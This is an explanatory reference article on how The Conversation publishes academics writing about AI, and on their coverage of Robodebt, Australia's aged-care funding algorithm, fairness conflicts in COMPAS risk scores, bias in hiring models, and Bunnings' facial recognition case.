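# The Conversation's academic articles on AI bias, ethics and present-day harms

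## How The Conversation publishes academics on AI

The Conversation is a nonprofit network of news sites that publishes articles written by academics and edited by professional journalists. It began in Melbourne, Australia, in March 2011, and anyone may read or republish its articles for free. Many of its articles on artificial intelligence (AI) deal with harm that software is already doing, through scoring that disadvantages some groups, government decisions that no official has properly checked, facial recognition, and deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video of real people. Readers often find these articles on a newspaper's or broadcaster's site, under a professor's byline. How reliable such an article is depends a good deal on how it came to be published.

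Four Australian universities and one government-funded research institute paid for The Conversation's launch, according to *Does engagement predict research use?* (Zardo, Barnett and colleagues, 2018), a study of its Australian readers. A British edition followed in 2013, an American one in 2014, African and French ones in 2015, and later others in Canada, Indonesia, New Zealand, Spain and Brazil. By 2025 there were 10 editions working in 14 countries, according to *Taking research beyond researchers* (2025), The Conversation's training slides for British academics. Each edition has its own editor and staff, so articles on Australian welfare debts and American sentencing software come from different newsrooms, but all editions work under The Conversation's *Global Editorial Guidelines* (2021).

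The Conversation's funding sources differ by country. In Australia and New Zealand, reader donations and grants from trusts and foundations made up 52% of funding in 2025, and universities and research partners paid another 39%, according to its *Stakeholder Report 2025* (2025). A jobs board, training courses, some advertising and interest supplied the rest. The American edition had an annual budget of $6.1 million, with foundations as the largest source and universities second, according to its *2025 Impact Report* (2025). Authors are unpaid, according to *The Conversation*, Lund University's guide for its staff.

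Universities employ the authors, help to pay the editors and gain from the publicity, so they have a real interest in what The Conversation publishes, though a fairly diffuse one when the subject is AI. A grant or consultancy from a technology company would be a more direct conflict of interest, which The Conversation handles through disclosure.

### From pitch to publication

An article starts when an editor seeks out an expert or an academic pitches an idea. *Writing, pitching and training*, an older guide from The Conversation with readership figures up to 2017, estimates that editors initiated perhaps 70% of pieces in the British edition. The Conversation warns prospective authors that its Australian editors publish about 4,000 articles a year but receive many thousands more pitches.

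The Conversation's global guidelines normally require authors to have a formal connection to a university or accredited research body, and generally to be at least PhD candidates. They can write only on subjects where they have significant research expertise, except in exceptional circumstances. The British editors exclude people at think tanks, charities, government agencies and industry research departments, as well as independent researchers, according to The Conversation's *Pitch an article idea to the editors*. Engineers at companies that build large AI models and staff at charities that study catastrophic AI risk therefore cannot write for the British edition unless they also hold an academic post.

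Once an editor accepts a pitch, the editor and the academic agree on a brief and a length, usually 800 words. The academic writes a draft. The Conversation tells Australian academics that the editor then edits the draft, finds pictures, writes the headline and returns the text for checks and approval. The lead author must approve the piece, including the headline and captions, before it is published, and the edition's chief editor has the final say over what to publish. The Conversation tells British authors to expect an analysis article to take a few days to a week, which is fast by academic standards.

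Editors also push for a particular kind of writing. In the British slides, The Conversation advises academics to "Make a point or two – not all of them" and never to end with a call for more research. One exercise concerns a "mother" robot that builds its own "children" and improves them over generations. The academic's draft opens with science-fiction doomsday scenarios, and the headline is about "why it won't take over the world". The draft describes work on robot design, with takeover as the news angle, but a hurried reader could think someone had studied takeover itself.

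Authors must declare any affiliation or funding that is relevant to their subject, or could appear to be, including shares in a relevant company. The Conversation publishes the declaration alongside the article. It treats declared interests mainly as information for readers and does not usually refuse an article because of them, but an editor who judges a conflict impossible to overcome should consider a different author.

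After publication, other outlets may republish the article for free under a Creative Commons Attribution/No derivatives licence, according to The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines*. They may run it on pages with advertisements, but they must credit the author and institution, link back, and get the author's approval for any material change or translation. By The Conversation's count, more than 1,100 outlets republished articles from its Australian and New Zealand editions in 2025, including the Australian public broadcaster ABC and *The Guardian*. Any errors in an article are republished with it. The Conversation undertakes to tell all republishers about corrections, but it cannot make them correct their copies.

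### What the process guarantees

Each article is written by a named academic in a relevant field, who has approved the text and had to declare any interests. The Conversation commits its editors to fact-checking all their output and correcting mistakes publicly. Complaints go first to the commissioning editor and the author, the two people who made the article. A complainant who is still unhappy can go to the chief editor, who may pass the matter to an editorial board.

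The Conversation does not put ordinary articles through peer review, in which independent specialists examine a study before a journal publishes it. The older British guide has one exception, the Fact Check, in which a second academic reviews the first one's verdict on a public claim. An article may well summarise peer-reviewed research, and The Conversation asks academics with new findings to wait until their research has passed peer review. But in the same advice, it describes most of its output as expert insight or analysis of current affairs. The British edition's long reads may also include unpublished investigative research.

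Articles on the same facial-recognition system can therefore make different kinds of claims. One might summarise a measured error rate, another might give a lawyer's reading of a privacy statute, and a third might argue that the police should not have the system. They share a layout and byline format. A law professor's authority on the statute does not extend to the error rate, so the reader has to notice which kind of claim an article is making.

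The Conversation does not require each article to be balanced. Its guidelines allow a piece to argue a position "to the possible exclusion of other ideas" if the author does not leave out relevant facts for convenience. Editors are supposed to commission other serious views over time, but they generally turn down articles that merely rebut an earlier one. Critics can pitch a separate analysis or post a comment. However, The Conversation opens comments only on selected articles, typically for 72 hours, so a weak argument can stay on the site for years with no visible reply.

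### Who reads the articles and what they do with them

The Conversation's audience figures are large, but they count page views. Each copy that another site republishes should carry an invisible one-pixel image that registers a view, and The Conversation filters out bot traffic. The figures do not measure how many people opened an article or how far they read, and they exclude print readers.

Articles from the Australian and New Zealand editions drew an average of 12.3 million page views a month in 2025, including republication, according to The Conversation. The Conversation's *Impact Report* (2026) gives 10.4 million a month for April to June 2026, and its *Impact Report* (2025) gives 13.3 million a month for the same period of 2025, though the two figures may have been counted differently. The British edition recorded 118 million page views in 2024. For the American edition, The Conversation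 gives a 2025 figure of 119 million, described in one place as "readers" and in another as the number of times people read its articles; only the second can be right. All of these totals cover every subject, not just AI.

A typical article reaches far fewer people. Marina Joubert and Lars Guenther, who study science communication, analysed the 4,276 articles that the African edition published between May 2015 and May 2019. They found an average of 3,273 reads and 12 republications per article, according to Stellenbosch University's *#Researchforimpact* (2020). That average probably overstates how many people read an ordinary article, because a few very popular ones raise it. One American article on a drug recall, for example, drew 1.7 million reads in under a week in 2025. In another analysis, covering the African edition's first five years, Joubert and Guenther (2021) found that news media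 more often republished stories on politics and economics, while social media users more often shared those on education, conservation and art.

For what readers do with the articles, the most detailed evidence is the study by Zardo and colleagues. They used the outlet's 2016 annual survey of its Australian readers, which it advertised on its site, in its newsletter and on social media, and which 7,772 people completed and agreed to share. Respondents ticked boxes for the ways in which they had used articles:

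| Use of articles | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Informing discussion and debate at work | 71% |
| Changing their own behaviour or attitudes | 53% |
| Supporting an existing strategy, policy or decision at work | 17% |
| Developing documented strategy, policy, presentations or decisions | 15% |

The team then looked for what predicted each use, partly with logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the odds of an outcome when the other factors stay the same. The odds of using articles to develop policy or strategy were 3.2 times as high for politicians, policy officers and other government employees as for people in other roles. They were 4.3 times as high for respondents who had used an article in a report as for those who had not, which is unsurprising because the two answers overlap.

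Keen readers are more likely to answer reader surveys, so these percentages are probably higher than they would be across the whole readership. Zardo and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was not random, that they could not calculate a response rate, and that they could not link answers to particular articles. They still conclude that the outlet offers an effective model for getting research into use. Because the survey had no comparison group and relied on self-reports, it supports only the narrower claim that some officials use these articles in their work. It does not show whether the articles were accurate or improved any policy.

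### The AI coverage and its vocabulary

The Conversation's academic articles on AI cover a wide range of subjects. In 2025 the Australian edition published a piece by Noel Castree, of the University of Technology Sydney, on Palantir, a data-analysis company that, in the headline's words, "helps the US government monitor its citizens". The Conversation lists it among the year's top pieces in the books section, and also reports that the New Zealand edition covered deepfakes and the ethics of generative AI that year. Also in 2025, the American edition published an article that was more a forecast than a report of harm already done, arguing that AI was about to alter military command structures. According to The Conversation, two US military commands then invited its author to talk about it, and it circulated among Marine Corps generals.

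Most of the articles in this reference concern present-day harms, meaning damage that AI or other automated systems now in use do to identifiable people or institutions. The definition includes other automated systems because public debate often calls quite simple software AI. Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or largely settle, a decision about a person. The software may be a rules-based algorithm, which follows steps that people wrote in advance, or a machine-learning model, which derives its behaviour from data. Robodebt, the Australian government scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, used a rules-based algorithm. Algorithmic bias is systematic error or disadvantage that a system imposes on some groups more than on others, and it can arise in both kinds of system.

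Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to civilisation. AI safety is research and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems under control and prevent catastrophe. The distraction argument is the claim that focusing on existential risk draws attention or resources away from present-day harms.

The false-positive rate also differs from the false discovery rate. Suppose a welfare agency screens 10,000 people, of whom 500 owe it money. Its software flags 400 of those 500, along with 950 of the 9,500 who owe nothing. The false-positive rate is the share of people without a debt who are wrongly flagged, which is 950 out of 9,500, or 10%. The false discovery rate is the share of flags that are wrong, which is 950 out of 1,350, or about 70%. The agency could therefore truthfully say that it wrongly flags only one in ten people who owe nothing, even though about seven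 in ten of its debt letters are mistakes.

The gap exists because so few of the people screened owe anything. If 5,000 of the 10,000 owed money, and the software still caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it would produce 4,000 correct flags and 500 wrong ones. The false-positive rate would still be 10%, but the false discovery rate would fall to about 11%.

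## Robodebt and the welfare algorithms that followed

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government launched in 2016 to recover supposed overpayments from current and former welfare recipients. The government expected it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Academics have written about it in The Conversation since at least 2020, describing it as both a legal and a mathematical failure. More recently, they have compared it with the software that now sets older Australians' home-care funding.

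### How the scheme raised a debt

Centrelink, Australia's welfare payments agency, calculates each payment from what the person earned that fortnight, while the tax office records income by the year. The public policy scholar Peter Whiteford writes in *Debt by design* (2021) that the government had matched the two sets of records since 1991, but that officers used to examine each discrepancy and collect details from employers before deciding that someone owed money.

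Robodebt cut out most of that work. Software compared the income a person had reported to Centrelink with their yearly income in tax records. If the two did not match, the department wrote to ask the person to submit evidence of their fortnightly earnings through an online portal, in some cases going back to 2010. When people could not supply it, the software divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging. It then recalculated each payment using the averaged income and raised a debt for the difference.

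The Social Security Act requires the government to prove that a debt exists, but Robodebt in effect made recipients prove that it did not. It also made investigations very cheap. Whiteford, citing a Senate inquiry, reports that the department carried out about 20,000 debt interventions in 2015–16 and nearly 800,000 in 2016–17. The legal scholar Terry Carney (2026), in *Australian Social Services Scandals*, adds that the department at one stage deliberately left phone numbers and email addresses off its debt notices. The department's own data showed that fewer than one in ten of its clients had stable fortnightly incomes. Carney sat on the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions and helped to rule Robodebt unlawful there.

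In November 2019 the Federal Court held in *Amato v Commonwealth* that a debt calculated this way lacked proper evidence. A year later the government settled a class action covering about 400,000 people. It agreed to refund A$720 million, drop claims for another A$398 million, and pay A$112 million in compensation and legal costs. A second settlement in 2025 cost a further A$548.5 million.

The royal commission into the scheme reported in July 2023 and endorsed a judge's description of Robodebt as "a massive failure of public administration". According to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the commission put the total at 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, with A$1.751 billion to repay or write off. Carney finds it most worrying that tribunals, ombudsmen and other checks almost all failed to stop the scheme.

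### Why averaging produces false debts

The statistician Noel Cressie explained the arithmetic in The Conversation in March 2023, just after the commission's public hearings ended. His explanation is based on Jensen's inequality, a theorem about applying a curved rule to an average.

A hypothetical benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$300, so it reaches zero at earnings of A$1,300. A casual worker who earns A$1,000 and A$1,600 in alternate fortnights is entitled to A$150 and A$0. Averaging puts the worker's earnings at A$1,300 every fortnight, which gives no entitlement. Over 26 fortnights, the worker correctly receives 13 payments of A$150, and the software bills the worker for all A$1,950.

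Plotted against earnings, the payment is flat at first, then slopes down, then is flat again at zero. Where the slope meets zero, the line bends upwards, which mathematicians call convex. Jensen's inequality says that for a convex function *f*, the value at the average is never more than the average of the values:

*f*(average earnings) ≤ average of *f*(earnings)

Around that bend, averaging can therefore only understate what people should receive, which creates false debts. At the other bend, where the payment starts to fall, the line is concave and the inequality is reversed, so averaging overstates the entitlement and makes it look as if Centrelink owes the person money. On the straight stretch between the bends, the errors cancel out.

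| Earnings in alternate fortnights | Correct payments | Payment after averaging | Result over 26 fortnights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A$1,000 and A$1,600 | A$150 and A$0 | A$0 | False debt of A$1,950 |
| A$600 and A$1,000 | A$350 and A$150 | A$250 | No error |
| A$100 and A$500 | A$500 and A$400 | A$500 | False credit of A$1,300 |

Cressie calls the last result a "Robocredit" and notes that the scheme never issued one. He suggests that a line of code may have made the software ignore credits. This is a guess, but it would fit a scheme meant to recover money. His claim that Robodebt "broke laws of mathematics" is figurative. The averaging followed Jensen's inequality, and the mistake was to treat the output as evidence of what people owed.

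Averaging can also create false debts that Jensen's inequality does not cover, by moving wages from months when someone was off benefits into months when they were on them. Monika Sarder, writing in The Conversation in 2020, gave the example of a graphic designer who found no work for nine months and then earned A$12,000 in the last three months of the financial year. If she claimed the invented benefit for 20 fortnights and then earned A$2,000 in each of the remaining six, she correctly received A$10,000. Averaging assigns her about A$462 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and so produces a false debt of about A$1,600. If the software had compared entitlements over all 26 fortnights, it would have shown a credit of about A$900.

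### Errors in the articles

Cressie estimates Robodebt's false-positive rate at about 80% by dividing the 470,000 debts that the government conceded were false by the roughly 567,000 raised through averaging. That division gives about 83%, and the result is a false discovery rate, the share of debts raised that were false. Oddly, Cressie describes the false-positive rate correctly a few paragraphs earlier, where he proposes simulating people who owe nothing and counting how often the algorithm assigns them a debt.

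A real false-positive rate would also count the people the scheme rightly cleared, and Cressie's round figures allow a rough estimate. He says there were about a million income reviews and 81% led to a debt, so at most 190,000 correctly cleared someone. If all 470,000 false debts fell on people who owed nothing, the false-positive rate among those reviewed was at least 71%. That is still far above the few percent at which he says data scientists would stop a system.

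Both rates also depend on the assumption that every unlawful debt was incorrect. The Federal Court objected that averaging gave no proper evidence of a debt, but some of these people may have owed something that a proper investigation would have found, so nobody can calculate the true rate from the refund figures. The royal commission's figure of 794,000 debts, published after Cressie wrote, is a different and larger count, so dividing one set of figures by the other would be a mistake.

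Cressie also repeatedly calls the algorithm AI, though it was a rules-based algorithm that did division and subtraction. Carney quotes a Senate committee's definition of AI as a system that generates outputs "without explicit programming", which income averaging does not meet. The label matters because it makes the fault sound obscure. Pursuit's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* points out that the algorithm was simple enough for its harms to be entirely predictable.

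Sarder makes a legal error by attributing the ruling against Robodebt to the High Court, when it came from the Federal Court. Her argument does not depend on which court ruled, but a reader would think that the scheme had lost in Australia's highest court.

### Did the technology fail, or the policy?

Cressie writes of "technological overreach" and a bad algorithm that testing would have exposed. Whiteford places the failure in the policy itself. He argues that studies of failed government programs usually describe a reasonable aim and poor implementation, but Robodebt was wrong from the moment officials formulated it, because the money it pursued was not an overpayment under the Act and better code could not have changed that.

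In *A failure of artificial intelligence*, an article from the University of Adelaide's Stretton Institute, Adam Graycar and Adam Masters reach much the same conclusion. They quote the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel: "The problem with Robodebt was the policy, not the technology." They also show that the scheme made little financial sense. By the agency's own figures, the government spent A$606 million to recover A$785 million, before paying for the settlement.

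Whiteford calls the failure intentional and raises the possibility of "policy malfeasance", while Graycar and Masters see no evidence of evil intent at the outset. These positions are closer than they sound, because Whiteford's strongest evidence concerns what happened later. He finds that policymakers seem to have known by the first half of 2017 that the scheme was unlawful, and that they kept it running until 2019.

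That evidence also weakens the case for Cressie's proposed remedy, a "digital twin", or simulation, that would have revealed the error rate before launch. The simulation would have been a sensible precaution, but it helps only officials who do not know that something is wrong and would stop if they did.

The debts were therefore invalid for reasons of policy and law, but automation made them so numerous. A clerk averaging incomes by hand would have produced equally unlawful debts, but could not have produced 20,000 letters a week. Carney reports that scholars broadly agree on Robodebt's harms but disagree about how much to blame law, bureaucracy and technology. In his view, the absence of human decision-makers made Robodebt specifically a disaster of automated decision-making.

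The software itself was at fault in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which suspends or cancels jobseekers' payments when they miss their obligations. Parliament changed the law so that cancellation required a discretionary decision about the person's circumstances, but the Ombudsman found in August 2025 that nobody had reprogrammed the system to match. Carney considers the policy behind the framework sensible and its administration incompetent, almost the reverse of Robodebt. Only about 50 people a quarter lost payments permanently. But in one quarter the system suspended payments to 194,670 of the 641,135 people it covered, and even a short suspension can leave someone on a very low income without food or rent. The responsible agencies accepted the Ombudsman's recommendations, according to *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (Commonwealth Ombudsman,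 2025).

### The aged-care algorithm

In April 2026 The Conversation published two articles on the Integrated Assessment Tool, which since November 2025 has determined how much funding older people receive under Support at Home, the government's home-care program. Laura Davy, a policy lecturer at the Australian National University, wrote one, which Open Forum republished as *How computers decide who gets care*. Hal Swerissen, a health-policy academic, wrote the other, which Open Forum republished as *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*.

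An assessor interviews the older person and enters answers about mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances. The tool turns the answers into scores, then applies fixed rules to place the person in one of eight funding classes, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority in the queue. Swerissen calculates that being placed one class too low can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year.

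Swerissen mainly objects that the designers never properly validated the scoring. He says they should have assessed many people, recorded the care each one needed, and checked whether that care led to good outcomes. He finds no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support each set of answers implied, although experts disagree on such estimates.

He also argues that errors compound across the 11 validated questionnaires the tool combines, which is only partly right. If each questionnaire were correct 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be correct for only about 57% of people. But a single wrong score may not change a person's funding class, and errors in opposite directions can cancel. Only the validation study he asks for could show how often the final class is wrong.

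The health department's early guidance had promised assessors the power to override the result. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Davy describes a ban with a small set of predefined exceptions, while Swerissen says only that the government removed the power. The Ombudsman later concluded that the law gave assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

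Some critics call this "robo aged care". Davy thinks the comparison with Robodebt "doesn't quite work", because Robodebt sent debt notices with no human involved in individual cases, whereas the aged-care tool still needs an assessor to meet the older person. She sees a closer parallel in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for people with permanent and significant disability and is moving towards similar scoring tools.

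Her distinction is real, but it concerns who gathers the information. An assessor who can see that the decision is wrong but cannot change it offers little more protection than no assessor. There are stronger reasons to distinguish the two cases. Robodebt claimed money that people did not legally owe and made them disprove the debt, while the aged-care tool rations a limited budget and no court has ruled it unlawful. The scale of the aged-care tool's errors is also unknown, whereas there are rough estimates for Robodebt.

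Davy makes her case against the tool without relying on Robodebt. She asks whether people can see how it works, whether professionals can use their judgement, and whether anyone is accountable for the result. She argues that treating everyone the same way is consistent but unfair to people whose needs do not fit the categories. The health department says the tool is a rules-based algorithm, not AI. Davy replies that this is beside the point, and she is right, since none of her three questions depends on machine learning.

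### The government's defence and the reviews

The government has a reasonable case for standardisation. Money for aged care is limited, and if assessors judge similar people differently, some get help at the expense of others. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said the previous system had misallocated A$4 billion, which Davy accepts may well be true. Rae may have meant the A$4.2 billion that people in the old program had left unspent, a figure given in Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms*. If so, the figure is not evidence that human assessors had put people in the wrong class, because people can leave money unspent for many reasons.

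Older people made 989 requests for review between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. The department had finalised 606 of the 989. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while applicants withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. These outcomes add up to 541, leaving 65 finalised requests unexplained.

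Among the 224 cases with a decision either way, the department changed 59%. The tool's overall error rate is probably much lower, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a good case. It could still be serious, since many people with a bad result never ask for a review. Swerissen notes that applicants often do not know how the tool reached their score, which makes the score hard to challenge.

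The Ombudsman announced an investigation in April and reported on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had failed to comply with two of the Robodebt royal commission's recommendations. One called for plain-language explanations, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

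The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so Swerissen's question remains unanswered. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, months after Davy had called for its release. The Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a result.

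### Bills and reforms

Despite government opposition, the Senate passed a bill on 2 July 2026 that would let qualified assessors vary the tool's decisions. As Liao describes, the bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment. The Coalition, the Greens and independent senator David Pocock sponsored it.

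Rae offered a narrower change the same day. If an assessment organisation believes the tool has failed to capture someone's needs, it will be able to refer the case to the system governor, the official in charge of the aged-care system, according to SBS News' *'Damning admission'* (2026). The government expects this route to open in January 2027. The Ombudsman recommended legislation to let assessors' delegates substitute their own decision, but the department merely "noted" the recommendation. An independent review of the tool is due in the first half of 2027.

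The Senate's bill had still not become law by late November, when a Senate committee called for immediate legislation to allow overrides, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). Yesil Science also points out that an override would not fix the scoring. Swerissen's proposal addresses both problems by having assessors treat the algorithm as a guide and having the department use the cases where they departed from it to improve the scoring.

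The federal government began moving to regulate automated decisions generally in July 2026, under the Attorney-General (iTnews, *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*). Carney judges that reforms since Robodebt have restored adequate ways for individuals to challenge a decision, but do little to stop a badly designed system from harming thousands of people at once.

The next test of automated welfare decisions is the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). A 2026 government bill would let software make even discretionary NDIS decisions, narrow what those decisions can take into account, and weaken many of the usual protections, according to a June analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). Parliament has since passed the bill (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*). In *Legislation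 to secure the future of the NDIS passed by the Senate*, the minister, Mark Butler, says it makes the scheme safer, clearer and more sustainable, with safeguards for people who need continuous care. In August the advocacy group People with Disability Australia (PWDA) was still describing automated NDIS decisions as a plan, and urged the government to carry out the Robodebt commission's recommendations in full before going ahead.

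## Biased scores, facial recognition and deepfakes

In a 2020 article in The Conversation, Monika Sarder criticised Robodebt, which applied one crude rule to everyone. She also described a fault that can arise when software uses a lot of information about each person. Her example is COMPAS, an American program that predicts how likely someone is to reoffend.

### How a score can carry racial disadvantage

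According to Sarder, parole boards use the COMPAS score to help decide which prisoners to release early. Courts have also used it for bail and sentencing. Its inputs do not include race, but they do include answers to questions such as how old the person was at their first contact with the police and whether family or friends have been to prison.

Those answers depend partly on how the police behave. Suppose two teenagers both carry cannabis, one in a suburb where officers rarely stop anyone and the other in a neighbourhood where they stop young men every week. Only the second is likely to have an early police contact. Twenty years later, both could answer truthfully and get different scores for the same conduct. Sarder writes that police are more likely to stop and search Black Americans and to arrest them for minor offences, so such questions will tend to raise their scores. Leaving out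 race does not solve this, because the other answers are still partly correlated with it.

Sarder explains how bias could arise in COMPAS but gives no error rates to show how large it is. She also does not discuss the possibility that an early arrest may reflect heavy policing and still help to predict another arrest. In that case, dropping the question would make the forecast less accurate, and the designers would have to decide whether accuracy justifies penalising people for where they grew up.

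### Why a score cannot be fair in every sense

Sarder recommends checking for unfair bias while designing a system. That requires a measure of unfairness, and the common measures can conflict.

In a hypothetical example, a score is used to predict who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. In Group A, 500 people reoffend, and in Group B, 200 do. The score correctly flags 70% of the reoffenders in each group, and 70% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend.

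| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 350 | 140 |
| Wrong flags | 150 | 60 |
| Share of reoffenders caught | 70% | 70% |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A parole board can rely on a flag equally in either group, but someone who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B.

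This gap does not require any prejudice in the software. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches, and *r* the share of its flags that are right. Then:

false-positive rate = *c* × (1 − *r*)/*r* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The first two terms multiply to 0.3 for both groups. The last term is 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B, which gives 30% and 7.5%. Whenever the groups reoffend at different rates, a score that correctly flags some reoffenders and wrongly flags some people who don't reoffend cannot give both groups equal results on all three measures.

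Designers can equalise the false-positive rates, but only by giving up equality on another measure. If they lowered Group A's rate to 7.5% while keeping 70% of its flags correct, the score could flag only 17.5% of Group A's reoffenders. Alternatively, they could raise Group B's rate to 30% by flagging another 180 people who would not reoffend. The share of Group B's flags that are correct would then fall to about 37%, and nobody in Group A would be better off.

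In the best-known dispute over COMPAS, the American investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white people. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups, and both claims can be true.

People who demand that a score be "fair" need to specify what should be equal across groups. There is a good case for equal false-positive rates in parole decisions, because a wrong flag can keep someone in prison who would have done no harm. There is also a case for flags that are equally reliable, since otherwise the board would give the same flag too much weight for one of the groups. Deciding which matters more is a moral and political choice that people would still have to make even with more data.

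The calculation also assumes that the figures of 500 and 200 are accurate. Official records show arrests and convictions but miss undetected offences. Suppose 500 people in each group reoffended, but the police caught all of them in Group A and only 200 in Group B. The records would then count 300 reoffenders in Group B as people who had not reoffended, and an auditor working from those records could not detect the error. The unequal policing that Sarder describes can therefore distort both the score and the test of its fairness.

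### Data or decisions?

In *AI Doesn’t Create Bias, It Inherits It* (The Conversation, May 2026), Michael Mayowa Farayola traces AI bias to historical data. If a company used to promote few women, a system trained to predict "successful" candidates may favour traits that are more common among men, even if its data doesn't include gender. Groups that lenders once excluded may have thin credit histories, which a model can treat as a sign of risk even for people who would repay.

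Farayola's loan example involves the same conflict as the parole example. A lender can treat applicants with the same predicted chance of default alike, yet wrongly refuse one group more often and give another group more loans that its members later struggle to repay.

In an article republished in August by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, Bano and Zowghi (2026) put more weight on people's choices. People decide what data to collect, how to label it, which safeguards to build and how to respond to complaints, and any of these decisions can introduce bias or leave it in place. They mention a lawsuit alleging that screening tools from Workday, an HR software company, discriminated by age, disability and race. Workday denies the allegation.

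Their own evidence comes from two studies they published in 2025. In one, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4, since retired, and Microsoft Copilot a simulated recruitment exercise with 300 candidate profiles for four software engineering jobs. Both models favoured male profiles, especially for senior roles, and their pictures of preferred candidates skewed younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. In the other, they reviewed reported AI incidents by hand and found that almost half involved a diversity or inclusion issue, though reported incidents may not be typical of all AI failures. The recruitment exercise shows biased output but doesn't identify which decision caused it, so it fits Farayola's explanation just as well.

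The two articles largely overlap. Farayola also says that institutions choose the data and the objectives, and Bano and Zowghi accept that models learn from past inequality. Both articles call for involving affected people and monitoring systems after launch. But they lead to different first steps. If bias starts in the records, a parole agency should examine what its data measure, consider replacing the question about relatives in prison, and decide whether the system should reproduce past patterns or correct for them. If it starts with decisions, the agency should find out who approved that question and why, and make a named person responsible for reviewing the results. Bano and Zowghi recommend that kind of accountability and also teaching engineers some social science.

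Farayola's title overstates his case, as his own discussion of small groups shows. He says a hiring system can look fair to women and to each ethnic group overall, yet consistently disadvantage older women from minorities. One reason is that a model with few examples of a group applies patterns it learned from larger groups. This can happen even if every record is accurate, so the bias comes partly from how the model learns. Averages can also hide this bias. If a system is wrong about half of a group of 20 people and 5% of the other 980, its total error rate is only 5.9%.

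Bano and Zowghi's approach is more useful for assigning responsibility, because nobody can hold a dataset to account. But neither remedy removes the conflict in the parole example. Even with accurate records and a conscientious team, Group A would have the higher false-positive rate if its members reoffended more often. The team would still have to choose which inequality to accept, but it could at least publish its choice and its reasons.

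### Facial recognition in Australian shops

The Australian hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in more than 60 stores between 2018 and 2021. *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, by the law firm KWM, explains how the system worked. Security cameras captured the face of each person who came in, and software converted the image into numbers and compared them with a watchlist of repeat offenders and other people Bunnings considered a threat. A match alerted a small group of staff. If there was no match, the system deleted the customer's data in an average of 4.17 milliseconds.

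In *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, a 2026 article for The Conversation, Vladimirova argues against scanning people's faces without consent. A face is unique and permanent, so nobody can replace it as they would a stolen password. The law normally requires an organisation to get consent before collecting such data, but a tribunal had just excused Bunnings from asking. Vladimirova fears that other shops, workplaces and schools will now scan people without consent and also justify it as a safety measure.

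Bunnings argued that it faced serious violence and theft by repeat offenders. Its stores are very large, with several entrances, and sell axes and screwdrivers that can be used as weapons. Staff gave evidence of assaults and death threats. The tribunal accepted that no other security measure could identify returning offenders in the same way.

The privacy commissioner ruled against Bunnings in 2024. The Administrative Review Tribunal reversed her on the main point on 4 February 2026, according to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*. The tribunal asked whether Bunnings had reasonable grounds to believe that scanning every customer was necessary, considering how well the system worked, what the alternatives were, and whether the loss of privacy was proportionate. It did not have to decide whether the scanning was truly necessary. The very fast deletion helped Bunnings on proportionality.

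Bunnings lost on several other points. The tribunal rejected its argument that holding a face in temporary memory for milliseconds was not "collection". Bunnings also claimed that disclosing the system would tip off offenders, but the tribunal thought a warning might deter them. The tribunal found that Bunnings had not properly informed its customers or adequately assessed the privacy risks.

Vladimirova's account of the system and the ruling needs some correction. She writes that Bunnings used the images of everyone entering "to generate a searchable database of facial identifiers", which sounds as if it kept a file on each customer. She says the tribunal upheld every finding except the one on consent, but it also departed from the commissioner on proportionality. She bases her legal criticism on an exception for serious threats to life, health or safety, whereas KWM reports that the case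 was decided mainly on a separate exception for unlawful activity affecting a business. That arguably strengthens her warning, because far more businesses can cite theft than a threat to life.

The evidence that the system worked also needed more scrutiny. The tribunal relied on the large number of matches and alerts, but that number does not show how many were correct or whether violence fell. If 10 of every 10,000 shoppers were on the watchlist, a system that recognised all 10 but wrongly matched one in 1,000 of the others would produce about as many false alerts as true ones.

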